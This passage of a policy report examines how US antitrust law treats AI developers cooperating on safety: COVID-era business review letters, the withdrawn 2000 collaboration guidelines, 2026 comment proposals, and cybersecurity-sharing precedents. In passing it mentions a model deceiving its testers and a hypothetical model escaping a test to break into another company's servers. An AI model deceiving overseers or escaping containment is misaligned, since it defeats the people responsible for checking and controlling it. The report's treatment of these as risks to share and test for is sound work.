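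All five answers were favorable, but this is weak evidence of how strict the Division was, because nobody outside it knows how many requesters withdrew. The count of five may also be incomplete, since the Department of Justice's *Spotlight on Response to COVID-19* mentions six expedited letters, though the sixth could be a renewal of one of the five.

### The other letters of 2020

Only four of the nine letters that the Division issued in 2020 used the fast track. Wolters Kluwer's *Seven U.S. business review letters in seven months* (2020) lists three ordinary ones from the first seven months of the year:

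- The American Optometric Association wanted its purchasing group to buy optometric products for resale.
- The Association of Independent Commercial Producers planned an online platform where advertisers could collect bids from production companies.
- Avanci proposed to license 5G patents to carmakers as a single package.

The other two appear to be the September supplement to the IEEE letter, which revised an old answer, and a letter to ISDA, a derivatives trade group. ISDA wanted to change its standard contract documents, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Issues Favorable Business Review Letter*.

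2020 would have been a busy year even without the pandemic. The Division had issued one letter a year from 2015 to 2019, except in 2018, when it issued none, according to Bloomberg Law's *Flurry of DOJ Business Review Letters Breaks Trend* (2020). Wolters Kluwer suggested that some firms wanted an answer from officials they saw as friendly to business before those officials could be replaced after an election. If so, the number of requests depends partly on who runs the Division, and a shorter wait explains only part of the rise in requests.

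### What happened after the letters

Several of the plans had started before the Division answered, so they certainly went ahead at least in part. Project Airbridge was already flying in supplies, and the antibody makers had begun some of their work.

The effects of the cooperation are much harder to establish. AbCellera (2020) announced on November 9 that the FDA had authorized an antibody the company had discovered and developed with Eli Lilly, and that Lilly would supply the government with 300,000 doses. Both companies belonged to the group that exchanged factory data. But they had been developing this drug together since March under a separate arrangement that the Division did not review, so the authorization doesn't show that the exchange helped.

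The FDA withdrew its emergency authorization for hydroxychloroquine in June 2020 because the drug was unlikely to work against COVID-19. The withdrawal does not count against the Division, whose job was to judge the effect on competition. Similarly, a favorable letter on AI developers' safety plan would not be evidence that the plan makes anyone safer.

Neither the agencies nor private plaintiffs appear to have challenged any of the five plans, and there is no public sign that the firms abused them. This is only mildly reassuring, because abuse would be hard to detect. Three days after the first letter, Bloomberg Tax's *DOJ Clears Big U.S. PPE Distributors to Cooperate* (2020) warned that companies in concentrated markets might learn to coordinate more easily and keep doing so after the crisis. The distributors had promised to end their collaboration and restrict access to the sensitive material,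 but their staff would still remember what they had learned about their competitors. The same concern applies to AI researchers who spend months testing a competitor's unreleased model.

### How far the analogy reaches AI safety

The best argument for the analogy is that the Division treated the work's "potential to save lives" as a reason to approve the distributors' plan. AI developers could say the same of joint work to stop their models from helping someone build a weapon. But the distributors would save lives by bringing more masks to market sooner, which is also what competition law is meant to encourage. A coordinated pause would aim to improve safety by reducing output, so the developers would have to argue, like the engineers in *Professional Engineers*, that the public is better off with less.

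If AI developers told one another how much computing power each could spare for safety research, their plan would resemble the exchange in the antibody letter, and the Division might well approve it for the same reasons. But if they exchanged the same figures to check that nobody was training a new model during a pause, they would be using capacity data to enforce a limit on output, which is the use the Division feared, even if their motive was good.

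Government direction could matter more than output, though. The two-part test is whether a federal agreement or policy compels the firms to act and whether an agency supervises them. The cooperation does not have to expand supply, and the Division accepted that FEMA could decide questions of output. A pause that a federal agency directed under a clear policy might therefore carry less antitrust risk for the developers than a milder plan of their own.

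The agency would need legal authority. The Division traced FEMA's role to statutes on disasters and defense production, a declared national emergency and several executive orders. An official who only encouraged AI executives to slow down would not be compelling or supervising them. The test is based on the Division's reading of court decisions, so a judge in a private suit could disagree with how the Division applied it.

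Take three developers who discover in the same month that their newest models can help design a dangerous virus. They could respond in at least three ways:

- They agree among themselves to delay their releases for 60 days. None of the five letters supports this.
- They share the technical fix, and each decides alone whether to delay and for how long. This resembles the pork plan, in which farmers exchanged advice on methods but set their own numbers.
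- Each reports separately to a federal agency, which has the power to hold back a dangerous model and tells each developer what to do. This resembles the distributors' plan and fits the two-part test best, but it depends on a power that Congress or the president would have to give the agency first.

The second option is the only one the developers could start on their own with much support from the letters. It might fail, because a developer that delays alone could lose customers to one that doesn't.

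The plasma letter is a better guide for joint testing. A federal body could draft a common test, collect each developer's comments in private and attend the meetings where the developers settle the text. The developers would get a shared standard without seeing one another's weaknesses. They would have to let the government control the final text, and the plan would cover only writing the test, not exchanging results or models.

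Time limits fit AI safety cooperation less well. The COVID-19 requesters could promise to stop when the pandemic ended. Incident sharing has no natural end, so developers with one-year letters would have to keep asking for renewals, possibly from a new head of the Division each time. Still, a short letter would keep the Division from being stuck with an outdated answer like the one it gave Institutional Shareholder Services in 1987, and it would suit a single round of tests on one set of models.

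The Division would probably need more than a week to review a first AI request. Its lawyers had attended FEMA's meetings and could compare the distributors' account with what they had seen, and AmerisourceBergen's request largely repeated one they had just reviewed. They have no comparable knowledge of unreleased AI models. They reviewed the antibody request quickly without such knowledge, but those companies had an unusually easy case to make, since more doses of a needed drug are good for patients and for competition. The Division also based its analysis on the 2000 Guidelines in four of the five letters, including the antibody letter, and referred the pork producers to them for further guidance. The agencies have since withdrawn those guidelines, so the next requester would have to base part of its argument on court decisions instead.

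## The withdrawn collaboration guidelines and the gap they left

The Division based most of its COVID-19 letters on the 2000 Guidelines, which explained how both federal agencies judged joint work between competitors. They were the first joint guidelines to cover a broad range of such agreements, according to the FTC. A company's lawyers could follow the same steps as the agencies' staff to estimate the risk of a suit without telling the government anything. The agencies withdrew the guidelines on December 11, 2024, and as of early December 2026 they do not appear to have proposed a replacement. For the leading AI developers, the most useful part of the guidelines was probably a safety zone for research, which might have covered joint safety testing.

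### How the agencies analyzed a collaboration

The FTC and DOJ defined a competitor collaboration as one or more agreements between competitors, other than a merger, to engage in economic activity. Joint research, shared testing and exchanges of information could all qualify. The agencies' analysis had roughly six steps, and they could stop as soon as the answer was clear:

1. They asked whether the agreement was of a type that always or almost always raises prices or reduces output. If so, they challenged it under the per se rule.
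2. They examined the nature of the agreement, including its business purpose and any harm it had already done. They dropped the matter if the agreement and the firms' lack of market power together showed no harm. If harm was obvious, they challenged the agreement without a detailed study of the market, unless it had overriding benefits.
3. In less obvious cases, they defined the affected markets and calculated the participants' shares.
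4. They asked whether the participants could still compete with one another and had reason to, and whether new firms could enter the market.
5. If harm still looked likely, they asked whether the agreement was reasonably necessary to achieve benefits that they could verify.
6. They weighed those benefits against the harm.

The per se rule in step 1 had an exception for agreements that firms needed for an "efficiency-enhancing integration", in which they combined money, technology or other assets to achieve something they could not achieve separately. The agencies would apply the rule of reason to such an agreement, even if it set prices. Coordinating decisions was not enough to count as integration. In one of the agencies' examples, two carburetor makers agree that one will supply carburetors only for even-numbered model years and the other only for odd-numbered ones. They save on design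 costs but do no work together, so the agencies would probably have called the agreement per se illegal. The same reasoning would have applied to AI developers who agreed to take turns releasing models.

In step 4, the agencies looked at whether the participants could compete outside the collaboration, who controlled its assets and decisions, what financial stakes the participants had in it and in one another, how they protected sensitive information, and how long the arrangement would last. The agencies suggested keeping marketing staff out of joint research and giving sensitive data only to an independent third party. AI developers could use both safeguards in joint tests.

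The agencies also said they were more concerned about data on prices, output, costs and strategy than about other data, more about future plans than about historical information, and more about one company's figures than about aggregates. A yearly summary of past accidents across the AI industry would therefore have raised less concern than one developer's report on a model it had not yet released.

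The agencies thought most joint research helps competition. Their main worry was that participants would slow their research. They considered secret agreements to do so less likely than price fixing, because companies often do research in private and cannot easily check on one another. Joint tests of unreleased models would weaken that protection, since each developer could see the others' progress.

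A collaboration could also become unlawful as it grew. In another example, 25 small and midsize banks form a network of cash machines and agree not to join any other network. Ten years later, the network has 900 banks and 60 percent of the machines in one area, and the agencies would review the agreement again. An AI testing program that barred its members from other programs could face the same review if most of the industry joined.

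The guidelines would have suited safety cooperation poorly in two ways. First, the agencies usually judged effects over the short term and gave delayed benefits less weight because they are harder to predict. A test that might prevent a disaster in five years would have counted for less than a better product next year, and might not have counted at all. Second, the guidelines did not cover harm to competition from standard setting, although the agencies warned that they might sue over it. Developers who wanted to write a common safety standard would therefore have found only partial guidance.

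### The flashlight battery example

One example in the appendix closely resembles a coordinated pause. The three major flashlight battery makers each have a patent on a new battery that would last 100 years. Each could profit by being the first to sell it, but their total profits would fall if all three sold it. They agree to use only copper parts, which rules out the new battery because it needs zinc parts. The agencies would probably have challenged this agreement as per se illegal, since the companies do no work together and only promise not to make a product.

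In a coordinated pause, leading developers who could each release a better model would likewise promise not to. They would be acting for safety rather than profit, but neither the agencies nor a court would consider motive under the per se rule. The developers would have a better argument if they did joint safety research during the pause. Under the withdrawn guidelines, however, the pause would not have been reasonably necessary if they could have done the same research while still releasing models.

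### The two safety zones

The agencies created safety zones for collaborations so unlikely to do harm that the agencies presumed them lawful without looking into the circumstances, but they reserved the right to sue in "extraordinary circumstances".

The general zone covered a collaboration if it and its participants together had no more than 20 percent of each market it might affect. The agencies gave the example of two firms with 6 percent each and a joint venture with 3 percent, which were inside the zone with a total of 15 percent. A third firm with 6 percent would raise the total to 21 percent and put them outside.

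The research zone had no limit on market share. It applied if at least three other independently controlled research efforts had the specialized assets and the incentive to do very similar work. To decide whether another effort was similar enough, the agencies considered its size, funding, staff, intellectual property and timing, and whether it could bring the results to market.

The research zone protected a collaboration only from challenges over competition in research and development, which the agencies called an innovation market. They could still sue over the collaboration's effect on products already on sale.

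Neither zone covered per se illegal agreements, agreements harmful enough for the agencies to challenge without studying the market, or collaborations the agencies analyzed as mergers. But a collaboration outside the zones was not presumptively illegal, and the agencies put it through the ordinary analysis.

### Six hypothetical AI developers

A hypothetical market for AI models has six developers. Alder has 35 percent of sales, Birch 25, Cedar 15, Dogwood 9, Elm 8 and Fir 5. Three other firms with 1 percent each build products on other companies' models and do no comparable research. All six developers have the staff, the computing power and a reason to study how to test models for dangerous abilities, and some want to do this research together. The joint project would sell nothing, so it would add no market share of its own.

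| Developers in the project | Combined share | In the general zone? | Other research efforts | In the research zone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, Birch and Cedar | 75% | No | 3 | Yes |
| Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood | 84% | No | 2 | No |
| Dogwood and Elm | 17% | Yes | 4 | Yes |
| Dogwood, Elm and Fir | 22% | No | 3 | Yes |

The three largest developers' combined market share far exceeds the general zone's 20 percent limit. Alder and Birch each exceed it alone, so neither could use the zone with any partner. But all three can use the research zone together as long as three capable rivals stay out of the project. This condition makes sense for competition but is inconvenient for safety. If Dogwood joined, the project would cover more of the industry's models, but every participant would lose the zone's protection.

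The count of three is also open to dispute. If Fir's research were two years behind, the agencies might not count it as a close substitute. If Elm had no reason to study dangerous abilities, it would not meet the incentive requirement. If Alder controlled Fir, the two would not be independent. Any one of these facts would leave only two other efforts and take the largest developers out of the zone.

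Even with three clear rivals, the developers would need to be careful about what they learned from one another. If Alder learned from the tests that Birch's next model was weak, it might delay its own release or raise its prices. The research zone did not cover that effect on sales, so the agencies could have challenged the project over it.

### The withdrawals of 2023 and 2024

The agencies began removing their guidance on cooperation almost two years before they withdrew the 2000 Guidelines. The Division withdrew its health care policy statements on February 3, 2023, and the FTC followed on July 14. In Statement 6 of the 1996 version, the agencies had described how competitors could exchange price and cost information, and had included a safety zone for such exchanges.

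The loss affected industries well beyond health care. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), a series in which the business lobby questions a panel of antitrust experts, includes a response from one who had relied on Statement 6 for nearly three decades. Lawyers in many industries used it, the panelist wrote, even more than the 2000 Guidelines, which were less clear about information exchange. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, many companies and associations had also relied on the information-sharing safety zones when designing their data analytics. AI developers can share safety incidents without exchanging prices, but Statement 6 could have given their lawyers a model for handling sensitive data.

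The agencies explained the December 2024 withdrawal in a one-page statement, the U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Withdraw Guidelines for Collaboration Among Competitors*. They gave five reasons:

- Courts had decided many important cases on competitor collaborations since 2000, including *Alston*, and the guidelines did not reflect them.
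- The guidelines relied on older policy documents that were no longer in effect, including the health care statements.
- The safety zones risked creating safe harbors "that have no basis in federal antitrust statutes".
- The analytical methods were out of date.
- The guidelines did not deal with newer technologies and business practices, such as AI and pricing algorithms.

The agencies conceded that parts of the guidelines might still describe the law accurately, but they advised businesses to read the statutes and court decisions instead.

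The FTC's commissioners voted three to two to withdraw the guidelines, with the Democrats in favor and the Republicans against. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected only to the timing, 40 days before a new president took office. He agreed that the FTC should review its guidance from time to time and did not defend the guidelines' content.

Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, also criticized the timing, but her more substantial objection was that the majority had offered no replacement and no plan for one, which left businesses "grasping in the dark". In a footnote, Holyoak argued that the advice to read the statutes and cases assumed every business had an antitrust lawyer on call, and that by the same logic the FTC would not need to issue guidance on anything.

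Bedoya (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya*, defended the majority. He argued that the FTC had a duty to educate businesses and was failing in it by leaving up flawed guidance that they might mistakenly rely on. He answered the complaint about timing by writing, "We are not on vacation." He expected the next administration to issue new guidance.

The majority's reasons support revising the guidelines better than they support withdrawing them immediately. The agencies could have posted a warning about the outdated parts and left the rest in place while they wrote a new version. *Never Bad-Mouth Synergy* (2024), by the law firm BCLP, makes a similar complaint, calling the withdrawal "sparely justified". The lack of a discussion of AI, in particular, was a reason to add one. An AI developer with a question about joint testing learned from the withdrawal only that the old answer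 was unreliable.

### What was lost and what remained

The withdrawal did not change the law. Agreements that were legal on December 10, 2024, were still legal two days later, and no plaintiff gained a new claim. Companies could also still use:

- the court decisions on Section 1, including those the agencies cited when they withdrew the guidelines
- the NCRPA and its limit on damages
- past business review letters and advisory opinions, although some of them depend on the withdrawn guidelines
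- a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity, which the agencies expressly kept.

In the cybersecurity statement, the agencies wrote that "properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns". They repeated this in 2024, citing the value of such sharing and its very technical nature. AI developers who want to warn each other about hackers can therefore still point to a current policy, but that policy less clearly covers a warning that a model has learned to deceive its testers.

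Companies lost the agencies' shared framework, worked examples and numerical thresholds. A company can learn from a court decision how a judge applied the rule of reason to one set of facts, but not the market share below which the agencies will not challenge a collaboration. The framework also gave companies some assurance that the two agencies would ask the same questions, which matters because a requester cannot be sure which agency will review its plan.

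The Justice Department still keeps the text in its archive, marked as inactive. Alder, Birch and Cedar could cite it to show how the agencies once viewed joint research, and its withdrawal did not make the economic reasoning behind the research zone wrong. But pointing to three rivals would no longer be enough. They would have to show that the project was unlikely to harm competition in research, with no numerical threshold for meeting that test.

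### How much harm the withdrawal did

The debate over the safety zones is partly about what a safe harbor is. The agencies' objection would be decisive if they had presented the zones as making conduct legal, since only Congress can do that. The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments on DOJ/FTC Guidance on Business Collaborations* points out that the agencies used the zones to tell businesses which cases they were unlikely to bring, and that the antitrust statutes neither require nor forbid that kind of announcement. The DOJ had earlier described the zones as conditions under which the agencies would not bring a challenge, except in extraordinary circumstances.

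The center also argues that *Alston* made safety zones more valuable. The rule of reason, which the Supreme Court applied there, is expensive and hard to predict, so a company gains from knowing in advance that the agencies will not investigate. This is a good answer to the legal objection, but it doesn't fully address Bedoya's worry that a company might mistake a safety zone for protection from everyone, including private plaintiffs.

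The case against the 20 percent threshold itself is stronger. Market shares change quickly in a young industry and can be a poor measure of a company's power. Even Abbott (2026), who supports new safe harbors, warns in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* that a snapshot of market shares is a poor guide to how a collaboration will affect competition when technology is changing fast.

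Critics say the withdrawal further discouraged lawful cooperation. The technology trade group CCIA wrote in *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2026) that businesses had lacked meaningful certainty since the withdrawal. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were unsure how much they could lawfully tell one another about attempts to copy their models.

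Direct evidence for this is thin too, and three facts suggest that the withdrawal made a limited difference to the leading AI developers.

Anthropic was asking for antitrust guidance on safety cooperation by June 2023, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market advocacy group. The 2000 Guidelines were still in force at the time, so they had not settled the company's doubts.

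Large companies kept cooperating after the withdrawal. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a critic of the withdrawal, cites Microsoft's 2025 adoption of a Google standard for connecting AI agents in its *Response to the FTC and the DOJ’s Request for Comment* (2026). The firm argues that the uncertainty mainly burdens startups, which can't afford to have lawyers study every project.

In April 2026, sixteen months after the agencies withdrew the guidelines, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave companies including Google and Microsoft a preview of its Mythos model so that they could find and fix security flaws. The Competitive Enterprise Institute notes that Madhavi Singh, an antitrust scholar, saw a risk that the coalition would violate Section 1. Defensive security work is easier to justify than joint research on new models, but the project shows that the lack of guidelines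 did not stop rivals from sharing access to an advanced model.

The withdrawal therefore probably made an existing problem somewhat worse. In the example of the six developers, Dogwood and Elm lost the most, because they had been in both zones and would have the least money for lawyers. The three largest lost only the research zone, but that zone best fitted joint safety work.

### The 2026 inquiry

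On February 23, 2026, the agencies asked the public whether they should issue new guidance and what it should contain. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment for Guidance* states that the agencies wanted to build on the 2000 Guidelines. Ferguson, who had dissented in 2024 and was by then the FTC's chairman, said that the previous administration had acted "entirely out of spite and resentment". Assefi, the Division's acting head, called a replacement key to promoting certainty.

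The agencies asked which topics and technologies needed guidance, and which legal, economic or technological developments they should consider. Their examples included joint licensing, pricing algorithms, data sharing and agreements about workers. AI safety was not one of the examples, but the questions were broad enough for commenters to raise it. The agencies limited each comment to 18 pages and set a deadline of April 24. They seem to have extended the deadline, since the Competitive Enterprise Institute dated its comment May 21.

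### What commenters proposed for AI

Several commenters asked for safe harbors that would cover some AI safety work. Most of them already favored light regulation or had money at stake.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute wants a safe harbor for joint work on AI safety and security. It hopes industry-led cooperation will reduce the need for what it calls heavy-handed regulation, so the proposal also serves its wider aim of limiting government rules. It suggests that the agencies consult the government's cybersecurity and technical standards bodies when writing the safe harbor's terms.

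The institute would include "hallucinations", the false statements that AI models produce, among the safety problems developers could work on together. This may be too broad, since developers compete partly on how accurate their models are. Joint work on accuracy would raise the concern about a ceiling on quality that the Division mentioned in the plasma letter.

The institute makes a more precise proposal to update the 2014 cybersecurity statement, which the agencies wrote with technical data in mind, such as the internet addresses attackers use. In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum listed other information that AI developers need to share, including ways to get around a model's safeguards and attempts to corrupt the data used to train it. The institute wants the updated statement to cover such information.

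Alden Abbott, who was the FTC's general counsel from 2018 to 2021, submitted the comment from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University. Abbott considers the chilling effect especially costly in new industries, where the products that firms abandon may never appear. He proposes safe harbors for four kinds of AI collaboration:

- research and development before a product reaches the market
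- data centers and other infrastructure
- technical standards, safety testing and systems that work together
- information sharing about privacy tools and about moving users' data between services.

Under the third heading, Abbott would allow developers to agree on testing methods, a common vocabulary for incident reports, and safeguards against dangerous uses of their models. For joint research, he would require that any restriction on the participants be reasonably necessary to the project, that participants stay free to compete in selling products, and that firewalls protect unrelated sensitive information. He would deny the safe harbor to plain agreements on price, output, wages or customers.

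The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that argues for lighter enforcement in this area, focuses on market-share thresholds. It would restore the 20 percent safety zone and add a 25 percent zone for research and development, copied from a European Union rule that took effect in July 2023. A collaboration that later outgrew its limit would keep its protection for two years. The center points out that two firms with a combined market share of 22 percent could quickly confirm in Europe that their research project was lawful, but would need a costly legal review in the United States.

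Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI startups, and its proposal would suit them well. It wants safe harbors for joint testing of AI models and for sharing information about their misuse, among other things, but none for firms with market power in highly concentrated industries. It fears that large companies will use standards to keep smaller ones out. The agencies could measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the firms' market shares. For the hypothetical market above, the calculation is:

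35² + 25² + 15² + 9² + 8² + 5² + 1² + 1² + 1² = 2,248

The agencies' 2023 merger guidelines classify a market with a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Alder, Birch and Cedar would therefore lose the safe harbor if they had market power, which is likely at least for Alder. The smaller developers could still use it.

The proposals would have very different effects on a joint research project to test models for dangerous abilities:

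| Rule | Alder, Birch and Cedar (75%) | Dogwood, Elm and Fir (22%) |
|---|---|---|
| General zone of 2000 | Outside | Outside |
| Research zone of 2000 | Inside | Inside |
| International Center for Law & Economics: 25% for research | Outside | Inside |
| Competitive Enterprise Institute: safe harbor for AI safety | Probably inside | Probably inside |
| Abbott: safe harbor for research and safety testing | Inside, with safeguards | Inside, with safeguards |
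| Andreessen Horowitz: no cover for firms with market power | Probably outside | Inside |

A safe harbor based on size would do little for cooperation among the developers with the largest market shares, who may also have the most dangerous models. One based on the type of work would help them more, but it would also make it easier for a few dominant firms to use safety as a pretext for limiting competition. The research safety zone in the 2000 guidelines was a reasonable compromise, because it let large firms cooperate as long as enough capable rivals remained outside the collaboration.

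None of these proposals would clearly protect a coordinated pause. Abbott excludes plain agreements on output, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute quotes that exclusion with approval. The International Center for Law & Economics would keep the old exception for per se illegal agreements. Andreessen Horowitz wants the agencies to remain highly suspicious of competitors exchanging plans for output and innovation, which developers would have to do to coordinate a pause.

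The commenters come closest to agreement on cybersecurity. The Competitive Enterprise Institute and Andreessen Horowitz both ask the agencies to update the 2014 statement, and the International Center for Law & Economics wants a safe harbor for sharing information about threats. The agencies never withdrew that statement, so they could update it before finishing a full set of guidelines.

### Where the replacement stands

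In July 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce said the agencies were still updating the guidelines. Several of its panelists asked for the return of the safety zones, and one wanted the agencies to revive Statement 6. Another suggested general standards for sharing information instead of fixed rules on the number of competitors or the age of the data. General standards would be easier to apply to AI incident reports but would give developers less certainty.

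The agencies do not appear to have published a draft or a final version since then. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the experts who answered its question about AI safety cooperation opposed an exemption but saw value in agency guidance. One preferred guidance to a statute because the agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily when technology changes. That flexibility is a drawback for a company that has planned a project around the guidance, as the December 2024 withdrawal shows.

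Even if the agencies issue new guidelines soon, they might not include a safe harbor for AI safety. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that in September 2026 FTC Chairman Ferguson questioned the sincerity of AI companies that ask for more safety regulation while also seeking antitrust exemptions so they can agree on limits to development. Ferguson was talking about exemptions, and a safe harbor for joint testing would be a much smaller concession. But any new joint guidelines would need the FTC's approval, and he doubts the motives of the companies that would benefit most. Until the agencies publish something, developers who want to know how they view a particular plan will have to ask them.

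## How an AI safety proposal would fare under review

Neither agency appears to have published a letter or opinion on AI safety cooperation. The closest precedents are two letters on cybersecurity, in which the Antitrust Division let competitors share information about attacks and vulnerabilities. They suggest that AI developers could get a favorable answer on sharing incident reports, and probably on testing one another's models. The Division would be much less likely to clear an agreement to hold back models, mainly because the Supreme Court held in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) that competitors cannot justify restraining competition by arguing that competition itself is unsafe.

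### The electric power and CyberPoint letters

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) is a nonprofit that works on technical problems in the energy industry. By 2000, power companies relied on computers that connected them to suppliers, customers and rivals, and EPRI wanted them to share what they knew about protecting those systems. A presidential commission had recommended such sharing in 1997, and a 1998 directive required the Department of Energy to coordinate the industry's efforts.

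Under EPRI's plan, participants would exchange good security practices, weaknesses they had found in particular products, and possible fixes. EPRI would invite the makers of those products to take part. Later, participants might also report attacks as they happened.

Joel Klein, then the head of the Division, answered favorably on October 2, 2000. EPRI had made several promises:

- Any firm directly involved in producing or distributing energy could join on equal terms.
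- Participants would exchange only security information. They would not discuss equipment prices or any company's own prices, capacity or future plans.
- Nobody would use the program to negotiate with vendors.
- Neither EPRI nor any participant would recommend for or against a product.
- Each participant would make its own purchasing decisions and reduce its risk to a level it "individually determines to be acceptable".

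Klein thought the bans on discussing prices, purchasing and future products should be enough to prevent harm. EPRI had made its request on behalf of itself and its members, and the Frontier Model Forum could do the same.

The Division issued the other letter on October 2, 2014, to CyberPoint, a security company that planned a reporting platform called TruSTAR. Members would report attacks and discuss them in a forum, both anonymously, according to the Department of Justice's press release. National Law Review's *DOJ Issues First Business Review Letter Following Agencies’ Joint Policy Statements* (2014) lists the conditions for joining. Members needed a standard business identification number, good standing with government agencies and a minimum of technical ability. They also had to certify that they would not exchange prices, costs or output levels, or try to coordinate.

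The Department of Justice's digest of its letters gives three reasons for the approval: the plan's purpose did not suggest harm, the data was too technical to help competitors coordinate, and the safeguards were adequate. The Division also counted better security at lower cost as a possible benefit to competition. The lawyers David Fagan and Sumon Dantiki noted that TruSTAR would treat all members in an industry equally and let them encrypt their messages, but they did not think any single feature was decisive.

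Both letters help AI developers who want to share technical warnings. They offer less support for a plan that limits competition, because the Division saw little risk of harm in either case and so never had to decide whether better security could make up for higher prices or fewer products.

### Whether the 2014 policy statement and the 2015 statute still apply

In the CyberPoint letter, the Division applied the *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*, which it and the FTC had issued that April. The agencies said they would consider why companies were sharing information, what kind it was, and whether the exchange was likely to harm competition. One of their examples was a threat signature, a string of data that identifies a particular virus. It helps the recipient block the virus and contains no information about the sender's prices or plans.

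The agencies also cited two letters from 1998 about the Year 2000 computer bug. In one, to the National Association of Manufacturers, the Department approved an exchange of information about repairs but said it would be concerned if companies used the repairs as a cover for sharing prices, dividing up business or shunning certain suppliers. AI developers should expect a similar warning against using safety work as a cover.

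The policy statement appears to remain in force. The agencies did not withdraw it along with the 2000 Guidelines in December 2024, and there is no sign that they have withdrawn it since. But its general analysis rests largely on those guidelines and on the health care statements, which the agencies have also withdrawn, so a requester today would do better to argue from the EPRI and CyberPoint letters themselves.

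The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies more than either letter does. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, companies do not violate the antitrust laws when they exchange "cyber threat indicators" or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes, or help each other deal with a threat. A private plaintiff would therefore lose an antitrust suit over an exchange the act covers, but a letter would not defeat the plaintiff's claim.

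However, the act is about to expire again. It first lapsed on September 30, 2025. In February 2026 Congress renewed it retroactively for one year, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) reports that a stopgap now keeps the act in force until December 11, 2026, and that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it through 2035. As of early December, Congress does not appear to have done so. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked a long-term renewal because he wants it to include a free speech provision.

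If the act lapses, earlier exchanges will stay protected, but later ones will not. Accounts differ on how much this uncertainty matters. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat data, told Roll Call that he had not seen much change, although it may have discouraged new organizations from starting. *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (Alger, 2026) quotes a security executive who said that some organizations stopped sharing entirely during the 2025 lapse. The uncertainty would probably affect a new program among AI developers more than one that has run for years.

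The act covers only some of what AI developers would want to share, because it concerns threats to information systems and the data on them. If hackers tried to steal Anthropic's newest model, Anthropic could warn OpenAI under the exemption. It could probably also warn of a model that had escaped a test and broken into another company's servers. A report that a model had explained how to make a biological weapon would fall outside the act, since the danger is to people rather than computers.

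Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need, but wants Congress to add terms such as "distillation attacks", in which a company copies a rival's model by training on its answers. Felstead also sees some merit in applying the act to AI research but recommends an express exemption. Even then, developers would have to be careful about what else they shared. Under the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption*, the act does not permit boycotts or exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists or "information regarding future competitive planning", which would probably include release dates.

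### The 2025 tests as a base case

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for dangerous tendencies, then published their findings. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*. All of these models were already available to the public. The companies accessed them through the kind of interface that outside developers use, but with some safety filters relaxed, according to ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests*.

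The antitrust risk in such an exercise is very low. Either company could have bought access to the other's models and run many of the same tests without asking. The relaxed filters showed each company more about how the other's models behave, but not its release plans or prices, and neither company promised to change or withhold a product.

The Division reviews only proposed conduct, so the companies could not ask it to approve the 2025 tests. They would almost certainly get a favorable letter for another round, but it would add little because the antitrust risk is already low.

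The tests also came too late to keep a dangerous model off the market. Testing before release would be more useful and would give the companies a better reason to want a letter. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* suggests that they have considered cooperating further.

### A hypothetical request to test unreleased models

Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar, the three largest developers in the hypothetical market described earlier, want to test one another's models before release. They could describe the plan to the Division like this:

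1. An outside testing body opens a two-week test window every three months.
2. A developer with a new model can submit it in any window. The body runs the model on its own computers.
3. Testers from the other two developers try to make the model do listed dangerous things, such as attack a network or help design a virus.
4. The body sends the full results only to the developer that made the model.
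5. That developer decides alone whether to release the model, when, and with what protections.

The developers would have to disclose some facts that do not help them, including their combined 75 percent of sales. The Division would also need:

- the names of the developers that are not taking part
- the contract, the list of tests and a sample results report
- every related project they already have, and any understanding, written or spoken, about what happens to a model that does badly
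- the testers' names and other duties
- an honest account of what a tester could work out about a competitor's costs, abilities and release plans
- the reasons why the testing body could not do the work without the competitors' staff.

The last item needs the most care. Under the rule of reason, a plan can fail if the firms could reasonably get the same benefit with less harm to competition, and an independent tester is an obvious alternative. The developers' best answer is that their own staff know how such models fail and would catch problems the model's maker has overlooked. They would be more convincing if they cited a danger that a competitor found and an outside tester missed.

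Most of the safeguards in an AI safety proposal could come from earlier plans. One useful model is a 2014 letter to Flexi-Van Leasing and Direct ChassisLink, which lease the wheeled frames that carry shipping containers. The two companies wanted to let customers at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach return equipment to either company's sites. An outside service provider would make sure the companies did not exchange customer prices or similar information. The Division approved the plan.

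| Safeguard | How it would work | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
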